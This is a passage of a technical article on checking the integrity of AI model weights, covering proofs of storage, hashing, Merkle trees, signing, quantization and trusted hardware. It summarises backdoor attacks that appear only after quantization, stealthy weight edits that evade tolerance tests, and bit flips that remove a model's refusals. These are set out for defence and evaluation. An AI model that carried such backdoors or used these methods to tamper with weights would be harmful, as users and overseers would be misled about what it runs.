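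These timings are for E-PDP, however, which sets every multiplier to 1, and that is a serious weakness in a full check. In the first section's example, blocks 2 and 5 contained 12 and 30. If someone changes them to 13 and 29, their sum is still 42, and E-PDP accepts them. With the multipliers 3 and 2, the sum changes from 96 to 97 and the check fails. Random multipliers would miss this change only if they were equal, which has a 1 in 101 chance with the small prime in that example. Someone who tampers with a model could therefore pass a full E-PDP check by making one extra change that cancels the others in the sum, perhaps in a parameter that hardly affects the model.

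The server could even delete the model and still pass every check if the owner always asks for all the blocks. It would need to keep only the sum of the blocks and the product of their tags, a little over 4 kilobytes in total. Ateniese and colleagues defend E-PDP by arguing that a cheating server would have to store the sum of every possible sample. There are about $10^{140}$ such sums for samples of 101 blocks from a file of 1,000, but only one when the sample is always the whole file.

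The 1.8 seconds therefore covers reading and adding up the blocks, but not most of the cryptographic work of a secure check. In PDP with random multipliers, the server raises each tag to a separate power, and the owner does a similar calculation for each block. For the example model, that is about 3.4 million exponentiations on each side. In Shacham and Waters' version, the server instead does about 1.4 billion ordinary multiplications, one for each ten-byte number in the file, and the owner computes $f(i)$ for every block.

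## What do full hashing and Merkle trees guarantee?

Random sums let a company check a file that only the provider holds. If the company has its own copy, for example after downloading the model to run it, it can use a simpler check, which is to hash every byte and compare the result with a trusted reference.

SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. It processes the file in 64-byte pieces. At each step, a fixed formula mixes the next piece into the result of the previous step, and the result of the last step is the hash. If one bit of the file changes, the result of the step that processes it changes, and every later step starts from a different value.

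The later steps could in principle lead back to the original hash. Collision resistance rules this out in practice, because it means that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. If an intruder altered a model and its hash still matched the reference, the original and altered files would be such a pair. This argument requires only that the files differ, so it applies to one changed bit as much as to a million.

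An accidental change has about a 1 in $2^{256}$ chance of leaving a 256-bit hash the same. An intruder who alters someone else's model must match its existing hash to avoid detection, which takes about $2^{256}$ attempts. A dishonest publisher can prepare a clean and a tampered version together, so any pair with the same hash will do. The best general method for finding such a pair takes about $2^{128}$ attempts, or about ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

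The guarantee also requires an authentic reference hash. If the hash is on the same web page as the model, an intruder who can replace one can probably replace the other. Whoever computes the hash must also read the stored bytes, so a hash reported by the provider proves little. A company that hashes its own copy needs to trust only its own computer and software. Unlike PDP, the check needs no secret key, so anyone with the reference hash can repeat it.

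### A Merkle tree over eight blocks

A Merkle tree reaches a single hash by a different route. Suppose a file has eight blocks, $b_1$ to $b_8$. The owner first hashes each block separately, which gives eight leaf hashes, $h_1 = H(b_1)$ to $h_8 = H(b_8)$. The owner then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair:

$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \quad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \quad h_{56} = H(h_5 \,\|\, h_6), \quad h_{78} = H(h_7 \,\|\, h_8).$$

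The sign $\|$ means that one value follows directly after the other. Two more rounds complete the tree:

$$h_{1234} = H(h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34}), \quad h_{5678} = H(h_{56} \,\|\, h_{78}), \quad \text{root} = H(h_{1234} \,\|\, h_{5678}).$$

The owner keeps or publishes only the root, which is 32 bytes long for a file of any size.

A verifier who has all eight blocks can rebuild the tree and compare roots, which gives the same guarantee as an ordinary hash. If block 3 has changed, then $h_3$ has changed too, unless the two versions of the block collide. The input to $h_{34}$ is then different, so $h_{34}$ has also changed unless there is a collision at that step, and so on up to the root. An altered file can therefore match the root only if a collision occurs at some step.

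Ali and Cassioli (2026), in *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity*, put a label such as "leaf:" or "node:" in front of everything they hash, so that an attacker can't pass off a pair of hashes as a block of data. When a level of the tree has an odd number of hashes, a common solution is to pair the last hash with itself, but then a file of three blocks has the same root as a file that repeats the third block as a fourth. Including each block's position in its leaf hash prevents this. Ali and Cassioli's trees for tables and models include row numbers or names in the leaves, which has the same effect.

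### Why opening random blocks gives only the sampling odds

The tree also lets a server prove that a single block belongs under the root. To open block 3, the server sends $b_3$ together with $h_4$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{5678}$. The verifier hashes the block to get $h_3$, combines it with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, combines that with $h_{12}$ to get $h_{1234}$, and combines that with $h_{5678}$ to get the root. If the result matches the trusted root, the block is the original one. The server sends one hash for each level of the tree, which means three for eight blocks and 22 for the 3.4 million blocks of the 14-gigabyte model.

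A few random openings do not protect the whole file, even though the root depends on every block. Suppose the server changes block 3 but keeps the original 32-byte hash $h_3$. The table shows what the server can send in reply to each possible challenge.

| Block challenged | Hashes sent with the block | Value that depends on the old $h_3$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $h_2$, $h_{34}$, $h_{5678}$ | $h_{34}$ | Passes |
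| 2 | $h_1$, $h_{34}$, $h_{5678}$ | $h_{34}$ | Passes |
| 3 | $h_4$, $h_{12}$, $h_{5678}$ | None | Fails |
| 4 | $h_3$, $h_{12}$, $h_{5678}$ | $h_3$ | Passes |
| 5 | $h_6$, $h_{78}$, $h_{1234}$ | $h_{1234}$ | Passes |
| 6 | $h_5$, $h_{78}$, $h_{1234}$ | $h_{1234}$ | Passes |
| 7 | $h_8$, $h_{56}$, $h_{1234}$ | $h_{1234}$ | Passes |
| 8 | $h_7$, $h_{56}$, $h_{1234}$ | $h_{1234}$ | Passes |

All seven successful answers include a hash that the server computed from the original block 3. The verifier cannot tell that the block has since changed, because it receives this hash instead of the block itself. A single random opening therefore has a one-in-eight chance of exposing the change. Opening four different blocks at random raises the chance to one half, and only opening all eight makes detection certain. By then the verifier has received the entire file and could have computed the root directly.

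The server could even delete blocks 5 to 8, keep only $h_{5678}$, and still answer every challenge to the other four blocks correctly. In the 14-gigabyte model, a server that has altered 25 blocks needs only 800 bytes of old hashes to pass a check of 460 random openings 99.66% of the time, the same rate as for a PDP check of the same size.

Openings and PDP therefore give the same odds, but openings require the server to send more data. For 460 blocks of the example model, it sends about 2.2 megabytes of blocks and hashes, or somewhat less if it sends shared hashes only once, while a PDP answer is 148 bytes long. However, openings need no secret key, so anyone who knows the root can check them.

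An opening gives a full guarantee when the verifier already knows which piece it needs. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses openings this way to settle disputes about a model's answers. The model's owner commits to two Merkle roots, one for the weights and one for the graph of operations that uses them. A provider then runs the model and commits to its answer. If a challenger repeats the computation and gets a result that differs by more than rounding can explain, the provider has to divide the computation into parts. The challenger picks the first part with a wrong output, and the two repeat this until a single operation remains. At each round, Merkle proofs show that the part belongs to the committed model.

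The challenger finds the error by repeating the whole computation, not by sampling the tree. The openings then ensure that both sides refer to the same weights. When nobody disputes an answer, the protocol adds about 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

### What the tree is good for

For a verifier who reads the whole file, the tree's main advantage is speed. Ordinary SHA-256 has to process a file in order because each step depends on the result of the one before. The leaves of a Merkle tree can be hashed independently, so thousands of processing units can work on different blocks at once (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025, *Sentry*). Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, get most of the same benefit more simply by dividing large files into 1-gigabyte chunks, hashing the chunks in parallel and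 then hashing the list of results. The final hash differs from the file's plain SHA-256 hash, so the verifier has to know which method the owner used.

The tree also reduces the hashing needed after a change. If the owner changes one block of the eight-block file, they recompute only its leaf hash and the three hashes above it, instead of all 15. For the example model, a one-block update takes 23 hash calculations instead of 6.8 million. This helps when fine-tuning changes only a few layers.

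This shortcut is safe only if the verifier knows that the other blocks are unchanged. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) propose verifying new versions of a model by checking only the modified components and reusing earlier results for the rest. They warn that a saved result becomes stale if someone modifies the parameters after the check. An intruder could exploit this by changing 25 parameters in a supposedly unchanged layer, because the verifier would rely on old hashes of blocks it has not read, as in the eight-block example. Reusing results is reasonable only if something else, such as read-only storage, prevents changes in the meantime.

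#### Locating a change

If two roots differ, comparing the two trees shows where the files differ. In the eight-block example, $h_{1234}$ has changed and $h_{5678}$ has not, so the verifier can ignore the second half of the file. Comparing $h_{12}$ and $h_{34}$ with their original values, and then $h_3$ and $h_4$, leads to block 3. In the example model, finding one changed block takes 22 such steps. But the verifier needs the original tree as well as the root. With 4,096-byte blocks, the complete tree takes up about 220 megabytes. A verifier that hasn't stored the tree can rebuild it from an authentic copy of the file.

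A block number gives engineers little help in deciding how to respond to a change, so Ali and Cassioli build trees that follow the structure of the data. In a model stored in the safetensors format, each tensor (a named array of parameters) becomes one leaf, which covers the tensor's name, number type, shape and content. In a table, each cell becomes a leaf, the cells of a column form a subtree, and the column subtrees join at the top. The owner records the root on a public blockchain, where nobody can later replace it. But anyone can record a root there, so the verifier has to learn the owner's blockchain address through another trusted channel.

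Ali and Cassioli changed one byte of a model or one cell of a table in each of eight trials per file. Their trees identified the right tensor or cell every time. They acknowledge that the design guaranteed this result, since each tensor or cell has its own leaf, so the trials confirm only that the program works. In the largest model, an ordinary tree with 1-megabyte chunks left about 40 of 80 tensors as possible locations of the change.

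In a further test of eight harder edits, the trees detected all of them but did not always locate them precisely. Inserting a row into a 20-row table made the trees mark every later row as changed, because each leaf includes a row number.

The structure-aware trees took 3.3 to 5.7 times as long to build as ordinary ones for models and 4.1 to 29.7 times as long for tables. These ratios come from files smaller than 2 megabytes, and the one for models would probably shrink on a larger file. The extra time in the model tests was about 0.2 milliseconds per tensor. A model with 7 billion parameters has a few hundred tensors, so this would add less than a tenth of a second. However, at roughly 0.12 milliseconds per cell, a dataset with a billion cells would take about 35 hours, though that figure is for code written to run in a web browser.

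Ali and Cassioli also concede that a signed list of one hash per tensor would locate a single change equally well. The tree's advantage is that its reference is only 32 bytes long. Knowing which tensor changed may still leave many parameters to search. A single matrix in a large language model can hold 67 million parameters, so finding 25 flipped bits in it requires hashing smaller blocks or comparing it directly with the original.

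As described, the leaves for models also omit the free-text notes that a safetensors header may contain. Changing those notes would not change the root, but it would change an ordinary hash of the whole file.

#### Checking pieces as they arrive

A large model usually arrives in several pieces, or shards. If the receiver has a trusted hash for each shard, it can reject a bad one at once and download only that shard again. It can also accept shards from untrusted sources, since a wrong shard won't match its hash.

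*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a language model with 32 billion parameters on volunteers' computers around the world. The trainers regularly sent updated parameters to the volunteers in shards through relay servers. Each volunteer's machine joined the shards and compared the assembled file's SHA-256 hash with the trainers' hash. If the two differed, the machine discarded the file and waited for the next version instead of downloading the same one again, because that version would probably have been out of date by the time the second download finished.

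Jaghouar and colleagues note that checking each shard would have let volunteers pass shards to one another without trusting each other. They decided against such sharing because it would have exposed volunteers' network addresses to their peers, which invites attacks. The hash of the assembled file reliably detects damage in transit. But the reference hash travelled through the same relay servers as the model, so a dishonest relay could in principle have replaced both. The design therefore depends on trusting the relays, which the trainers controlled.

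### How long does it take to hash a model?

Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed several public models on a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 gigabytes of memory. Gemma 2B, which takes up 14 gigabytes like the example model, took 0.88 seconds to hash. The table compares this time with the times for their larger models and with Gan and Ghodsi's results.

| Source | Hardware | Model | Size | Hashing time | Throughput |
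|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meiklejohn and colleagues | 128 virtual processors | Gemma 2B | 14 GB | 0.88 s | 16 GB/s |
| Meiklejohn and colleagues | 128 virtual processors | Llama 3.1 8B | 30 GB | 1.05 s | 29 GB/s |
| Meiklejohn and colleagues | 128 virtual processors | Mixtral 8x22B | 262 GB | 157 s | 1.7 GB/s |
| Meiklejohn and colleagues | 128 virtual processors | Llama 3.1 405B | 2,276 GB | 1,941 s | 1.2 GB/s |
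| Gan and Ghodsi | Threadripper processor, sequential hashing | GPT2-XL | 8.6 GB | Up to 26 s | 0.3 GB/s |
| Gan and Ghodsi | RTX A6000 GPU | GPT2-XL | 8.6 GB | About 0.1 s | Roughly 90 GB/s |

The speed drops sharply after the second row because of the disk. The operating system can keep recently used files in memory, which makes rereading them very fast, but the two largest models did not fit, so the server spent most of its time waiting for their data. At the slowest of these speeds, the example model would take about 12 seconds.

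The GPU time for Gan and Ghodsi is estimated from two numbers they report. Hashing GPT2-XL on the CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function, and the GPU was 269 times as fast with SHA-3, the function that sped up the most. The estimate assumes that the 26 seconds were also for SHA-3, and it excludes the time to load the parameters into GPU memory.

The 269-fold gain also overstates the GPU's advantage, because the processor hashed the file sequentially even though it had 64 cores. For SHA-256, which modern processors have special instructions for, the same GPU was at most 30 times as fast, and an A100, a data-centre GPU, was 52 times as fast on GPT2-XL. Meiklejohn and colleagues show that ordinary processors also hash quickly when they work in parallel. The case for GPUs is stronger when a model goes straight from storage to GPU memory, because hashing it on the main processor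 would require an extra transfer. Hashing on the GPU need not take much extra memory either. Gan and Ghodsi's most memory-efficient version used 54 megabytes for GPT2-XL, while a version that first copied the model into one contiguous block needed another 8.6 gigabytes.

Spoczynski and Melara, of Intel, make larger claims for GPUs, but their figures are estimates. They estimate that a SHA-256 check of a 100-gigabyte model takes several minutes on a CPU and seconds on a GPU. Elsewhere they estimate that checking 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each would take 50 to 100 hours on a CPU. That implies a rate of 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes a second, at which the 100-gigabyte model would take about a minute or less, not several. Moving that model to the GPU would also take at least three seconds at the 32 gigabytes a second they give for the connection.

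For a verifier who holds the file, sampling therefore saves a few seconds on a model of this size, and perhaps half an hour on one of the largest. It saves even less for a machine that is about to load the model anyway. Meiklejohn and colleagues found that hashing a 1-terabyte file took 13 minutes, compared with 69 minutes to save the file. Detecting 25 altered blocks with 99% probability would require reading 17% of the file in random order, which would save hardly any time.

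Sampling still makes sense when the verifier doesn't hold the file, or when nobody would otherwise read it. An archive of 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each holds 500 terabytes, which would take nearly five days to hash at 1.2 gigabytes a second. The archive's owner could sample regularly to detect large losses early and hash each model in full before using it.

### Signed manifests

A hash comparison is reliable only if the reference hash is correct, so much of the practical work on model integrity concerns how to deliver that hash safely. The publisher usually signs the hash digitally with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can check that the hash came from the publisher and has not changed.

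*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a manifest, a list with one hash for each file of the model. Signing files separately could leave users with a mixture of files from different versions. The verifier checks the signature, hashes the files on disk and compares each result with the list. Someone who needs only some of the files can check just those. For extremely large models, the manifest can contain hashes of parts of files. The publisher can also compute a root hash over the list, so that other documents can refer to the whole model by a single value. Such a manifest is in effect a very shallow Merkle tree.

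CoSAI advises publishers to sign a model as soon as possible after training, because an insider could alter it before it is signed. Users should check the signature as close to use as possible, ideally just before loading the model into memory. A signature shows only that the files have not changed between signing and checking.

Publishers can lose their private keys or have them stolen. Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, removes the need to keep them. As Meiklejohn and colleagues describe it, the publisher's computer creates a new key, and the publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or Microsoft one. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the key to this account and typically expires after ten minutes. The publisher signs the model's hash, adds the signature to a public log and never needs the key again. The log is a Merkle tree, and Sigstore returns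 an opening to prove that the log includes the new entry. An opening suits this purpose because the user cares about one particular entry.

The log also lets publishers look for signatures they did not make. In Meiklejohn and colleagues' tests, signing added about half a second to the hashing time, mostly for contacting the log, and checking a signature added about 6 milliseconds.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has turned this approach into a standard for models. According to OpenSSF (2025), the signature is a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage the model, and they can sign with Sigstore or keys they already have. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the accompanying software is also a library that model hubs (websites where people share models) and machine-learning frameworks can build into their own systems.

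#### How many hubs use signatures?

Hubs have adopted signing unevenly. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* notes that NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes on its own hub, NGC. NVIDIA says that the signed manifest covers the weights, configuration files and tokenizer (the part that divides text into tokens), and that it signs just before publication. CoSAI recommends signing earlier, because a signature made just before publication would not reveal a change made between training and signing.

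OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, a hub owned by Google, that automatically signs each model during upload under the uploader's identity and shows users the result. This is convenient, but it ties the signature to whoever controls the account. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention that researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, another large hub. If a hub signed automatically, an intruder with such a token could upload an altered model and get a valid signature for it. The owner's best chance of noticing would be to see the entry in the public log.

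Hugging Face offers an older method, in which publishers sign each change to a model's files with their own keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found fewer than 2% of Hugging Face models used it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes signatures over a whole release as still rare on open hubs, which leaves templates and settings outside the signed files open to tampering.

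#### Hashes for training data

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which develops a format for signed records of where images and videos come from, has extended it to training data. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* suggests storing the hash of a dataset in such a record. If the dataset has many files, the record can list a hash for each. Most datasets are text or binary files that cannot contain the record, so the owner keeps it in a separate file.

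As the guidance says, the hash can verify that no poisoning attack has modified the data since the owner computed it, but it can't detect poisoned documents that the owner had already collected. The guidance also warns that an attacker can poison a model by changing how the owner divides the data into training and test sets, or by changing the order of the training data. A list of file hashes can reveal changes to the division if the owner records each set separately, but it can reveal changes to the order only if the owner records the order too.

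Gan and Ghodsi's system verifies a dataset while training reads it in a random order. It hashes each item and adds the hashes, so the total is the same in any order. The total is complete only when training has read the whole dataset once, so an altered item could already have influenced the model by the time the check fails. Adding hashes also has a weakness similar to that of E-PDP's plain sums, because an attacker who can alter many items may search for alterations that cancel out. A sum therefore needs a much longer fingerprint than an ordinary hash for the same protection, and Gan and Ghodsi's 64 bytes look too short.

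An ordinary hash protects a dataset or model only if the hash function is still secure. One sample record in the C2PA guidance specifies SHA-1 for a file of model parameters. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a dishonest publisher might be able to prepare two versions of a model that match one record. The other samples use SHA-256, for which nobody has found such a pair.

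## How can altered parameters run although the published hash is correct?

Users can run altered parameters even if their file matches its published hash, because someone may have tampered with the model before the publisher hashed it. The model that produces their answers may also differ from the file they checked. It may be a quantized copy, another model on a remote server, or the right model corrupted by a memory fault.

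### Corruption before the hash

*BadEngram* (2026), a paper on backdoors in language models with an added memory component, includes a defence against its own attack. The publisher signs a list of file hashes, and the user recomputes them before loading the model. In a test, this check accepted the original model, then rejected the backdoored one and identified exactly the six tensors the researchers had changed. These tensors connect the memory to the rest of the network, so a check of the memory table alone would have missed the attack. The paper also states that the full check can't detect a malicious model if the publisher signed it, or if it was signed after an intruder took over the publisher's build system.

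Testing a model before signing it can miss an attack, because an attacker can build a model that misbehaves only after someone quantizes it. Quantization rounds many nearby values to the same stored value. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, for example, every value between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. An attacker can therefore move a parameter from 0.31 to 0.27, which changes the full-precision model but not the quantized copy.

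Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, describe an attack that uses this freedom in three steps:

1. The attacker trains the model to misbehave.
2. For each parameter, the attacker calculates the range of values that quantization would round to the same stored value.
3. The attacker trains the model to behave well again, but keeps every parameter within its range.

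The result passes tests at full precision, and quantizing it restores the model from step 1. Dardini and colleagues tried this on models that translate military radio messages from English into Ukrainian, training them to confuse friendly and hostile forces. They measured no such errors at full precision, but after quantization the models made them in up to 85% of cases. The researchers acknowledge that using synthetic messages may have made the errors easier to teach.

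In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) extended the attack to GGUF, a file format many people use to run models on their own computers. The usual GGUF conversion searches for the best scale for each small group of parameters, so the attacker can't calculate exact ranges. Egashira and colleagues instead let each parameter move only towards its rounded value, and froze the parameters that determine the scales. This preserved most of the quantized values, which was enough for the attack to work. The table shows results for separately attacked models in a common 4-bit format.

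| Behaviour | Original model, full precision | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code without known security flaws (Llama 3.1 8B) | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Mentions McDonald's in its answers (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Refuses harmless requests (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Gives in to attempts to get round its safety training (Llama 3.2 1B) | 20.0% | 4.3% | 92.0% |

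At full precision, two of these attacked models look safer than the originals, which might attract users. A single attacked model wrote insecure code in all nine GGUF formats tested, so the attacker doesn't have to guess which format people will choose. Across those formats, between 11% and 44% of the model's code was free of known flaws. The attack takes some skill or tuning, though. Liu and Tsai briefly tried the published code on a model with half a billion parameters and did not get a working backdoor.

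Dardini and colleagues recommend testing the final quantized file as well as the original. Another defence is to add random noise to the parameters before quantization, so that many no longer round to the values the attacker planned. Egashira and colleagues found that this restored the security of the code, but the best amount of noise was ten times as large for one model as for another. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) proposes a different repair. Such repairs all change the quantized file, so its hash no longer matches that of a plain conversion.

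### From the signed model to the quantized file

A quantized copy of a sound model has different bytes from the original and therefore a different hash. The person who converts the model usually doesn't work for its developer. Liu and Tsai point out that the converter's signature shows who made the copy but not whether it is faithful. A converter can deliberately change 25 parameters and sign the result, or may unknowingly use a compromised program. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) mentions an attack in which such a program rounds parameters in directions the attacker chose.

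A third party can check the copy by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. Software developers already do this with programs, and over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, give identical bytes when rebuilt. To see whether this would work for models, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no model weights, and none of the other 198 recorded enough about the conversion for someone to repeat it exactly.

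This is partly because the GGUF format has no field for the compiler, processor type or arithmetic settings used in the conversion. On 19 of the model pages, the converter named the version of llama.cpp, the usual conversion program. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of the models. The zero therefore reflects missing records, and it may still be possible to rebuild the files.

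Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each of four repositories by the same converter, who discloses more than most. With only the information on the model pages, they could rebuild one of the eight files, an 8-bit version. Two settings were missing for the others. One was the number format of each tensor, because the converter had kept some at higher precision than the file name suggested. The published file's header does list these formats. The other missing setting was whether the compiler had combined multiplications and additions into single operations.

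With both settings, they rebuilt seven of the eight files bit for bit on an x86 processor, the type in most PCs and servers, and five on an arm64 processor, the type in recent Macs. The 4-bit file that failed on both processors came from an older version of llama.cpp, which adapts its code to the processor that compiles it. Two 8-bit files failed only on arm64, because the two types of processor encode blocks of zeros differently.

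The calibration data caused another problem. Many converters run the model on sample text to measure which parameters matter most, then preserve those more accurately. Liu and Tsai repeated this measurement for one model with the same text and program version. None of the 186 sets of values matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but using the new values changed 141 of the quantized model's 335 tensors. Converters therefore have to publish their original measurements, because others may not be able to recreate them.

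### Why honest conversions differ

Computers round the results of calculations, so combining two operations into one removes a rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. If it does the two operations separately, it rounds 1.0201 to 1.02 before subtracting and gets 0. If it combines them, it rounds only at the end and gets 0.0001.

During quantization, such a difference can lead the search to a different scale for a group of parameters, which may change the values stored for that group. The compiler Liu and Tsai used on arm64 combined the operations by default, but their x86 version of llama.cpp did not. Three of the four number formats they tested produced different results on the two machines.

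When the hashes of two honest conversions differ, a verifier who can't recreate the converter's settings has to compare the files parameter by parameter and tolerate some differences. Liu and Tsai measured how large this tolerance must be for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. They expressed each difference in standard deviations of the parameters in the same tensor. Between two honest 4-bit conversions, 0.22% of parameters differed, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Changing a stored 4-bit value by one step typically changes the parameter by 0.27 standard deviations, about 20 times as much.

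A verifier can therefore measure the share of parameters that differ by more than 0.1 standard deviations. Between honest conversions, this share ranged from 0.018% to 0.19%, depending on the machines and settings. A verifier that doesn't know the converter's settings has to accept up to 0.19%. A dishonest converter whose own machine causes few differences can use the rest of that allowance for tampering. About 1.1 billion of the model's parameters are in the 4-bit format, so 0.19% leaves room for about two million edits. If the verifier knew the settings but couldn't recreate them, there would still be room for about 200,000.

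The PrisonBreak experiments needed at most 25 flips to remove a model's refusals. That number is not directly comparable to Liu and Tsai's two million edits, which are single steps at random positions that a network may well tolerate. A second test catches large edits by measuring the biggest difference in the whole model. No parameter differed by more than 2.36 standard deviations between honest conversions, but moving even one stored value as far as possible exceeded that limit in every trial.

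An attacker can also choose edits that neither test will detect. In some groups of parameters, the steps are so small that a one-step edit stays below the 0.1 threshold. The Qwen model has about 4.7 million such parameters. Edits confined to them evaded both tests, but their total size was only an eighth to a quarter that of the same number of random edits.

### A targeted edit to one row

Even edits this small can change an answer if their effects add up. The Qwen model's embedding table has one row of numbers for each token. To score a token, the model multiplies each number in the token's row by a corresponding intermediate value and adds the products. It then chooses the token with the highest score as the next token. An attacker can raise a chosen token's score for a particular prompt by increasing the numbers in its row that are multiplied by positive values and reducing those multiplied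 by negative ones.

Liu and Tsai did this to a single row by moving stored 6-bit values by one step each. One step did not exceed the threshold for 95.5% of the values in the row, so they edited only those. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". A second edit made it answer a factual prompt incorrectly. None of their statistical tests detected either change. A third attempt, on "two plus two equals", did not change the answer, and they note that promoting an implausible answer may require larger edits or more rows. A row in this model has 1,536 numbers and takes up little more than a kilobyte, so the edits fit in one or two blocks of 4,096 bytes.

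If the verifier can rebuild the file exactly, comparing hashes exposes all of these edits. Liu and Tsai found that a single compiler setting, which stops the compiler from combining operations, made each of the four formats come out the same on both machines. The setting increased the 4-bit model's perplexity by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. As of September 2026, it was still not the default in llama.cpp.

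They propose that converters turn this setting on and sign a list of everything that went into the conversion. Independent rebuilders would then repeat the conversion and publish the results in a public log, so ordinary users wouldn't have to do it themselves. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false copy. However, the original model or the calibration data may be malicious. An exact rebuild of a model prepared with Egashira and colleagues' method would reproduce the backdoor and give a matching hash.

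Rebuilding a file also verifies only that file. Many users load an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that modifies a model's behaviour. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* presents an attack that uses a disguised adapter. Such an attack can leave the main file and its hash intact, so users have to check the adapter as well.

### What runs on a remote server?

When a provider runs the model on its own servers, customers have no file to hash, so the provider can quote the published hash while running an altered copy. The provider could sign a receipt for every answer, but as *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out, the receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

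A trusted execution environment (TEE) provides evidence that does not rest only on the provider's word, because the hardware signs a report of the software it has loaded. This process is called remote attestation. Checking a model this way takes four steps:

1. When the software starts, the hardware computes a hash of it, known as a measurement.
2. The hardware signs the measurement with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
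3. The customer checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of an approved version of the software.
4. The approved software hashes the weights it loads and signs the result, which the customer compares with the published hash.

The fourth step is necessary because the hardware's report may not identify the model. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that attesting an Nvidia Hopper GPU shows that the chip is genuine and running in its confidential mode. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that also signs a hash of the weights, including any adapter, and a fresh number so that nobody can reuse an old statement. To save time, the system hashes the weights once at startup and uses that hash for every answer, so changing the weights later would not change the signed hash.

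The TEE's isolation from the rest of the machine reduces the risk of such a change. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the host's operating system can't read or alter the protected memory, and the hardware encrypts the connections between the processor and the GPUs. An administrator with full control of the host's software should therefore be unable to replace the parameters.

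The customer still has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and the chip's ability to resist attacks that exploit timing or other side effects. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that TEEs are designed to resist attacks by software. This is a significant limitation when the provider is under suspicion, because the provider has physical access to its machines. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the list of approved measurements must also be up to date, or a customer might accept an old version with known flaws.

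Someone also has to inspect the approved software, because a program could hash the correct weights and then answer questions with different ones, and the hardware would still sign the program's measurement. Liu and Tsai make a similar point about using TEEs for quantization, where attestation can show that an approved program processed certain inputs but not that the program works correctly. They would use this method only when an exact rebuild is impossible.

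The survey reports that a TEE slows a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by under 7% and one with 70 billion by close to zero. A cryptographic proof of the whole computation doesn't require trusting the hardware but takes far longer. *FlashProve-Next* reports that the most efficient earlier system takes 71 to 93 times as long to prove a computation as a fast server takes to process a prompt. These proofs also cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. Its answers can differ from those of the model that the provider runs, in which case an honest provider can't produce a valid proof. Repeating the computation is faster than proving it, but the customer needs the weights, which the developer of a closed model doesn't give out.

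### Changes in memory after loading

A memory fault can alter a parameter after every earlier check has passed, and only a check of the loaded parameters or of the computation can detect it.

Many GPUs offer error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits with the data and checks them whenever the GPU reads it. On Nvidia's workstation GPUs, these bits take up 6.25% of the memory. They act as a weak checksum over every parameter. According to *GPUThor*, the error-correcting code can correct one flipped bit in each group of 16 bytes and detect two. If three or more flip, it may "correct" the data to a wrong value without reporting an error.

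Single flips are much more common than multiple ones. The attack in *GPUThor* caused 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four types of GPU with error correction off. In the parts of memory tested, 387 groups had two flipped bits and two groups had three. With error correction on, one of these GPUs had a detected but uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each error forced a restart. Error correction turned most of the damage into crashes but did not rule out silent changes. *FATCAT* (2026), which studies faults caused by electromagnetic pulses, warns that a concentrated pulse can flip several neighbouring bits at once. Small devices such as robots often have no error-correcting memory.

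#### Hashing the parameters again

A server can also hash the loaded parameters at regular intervals and compare the result with a trusted reference. *SilentStriker* (2025) dismisses such scans as "prohibitively expensive" for models with billions of parameters. That is reasonable for a scan repeated for every token, but much less so for an occasional check. Gan and Ghodsi's measurements imply that a GPU can hash roughly 90 gigabytes a second, so hashing the 14-gigabyte model would take about 0.16 seconds. Doing this once a minute would use less than 0.3% of the GPU's time. The server could still give altered answers for up to a minute, and the check would miss a fault that disappeared before the next scan.

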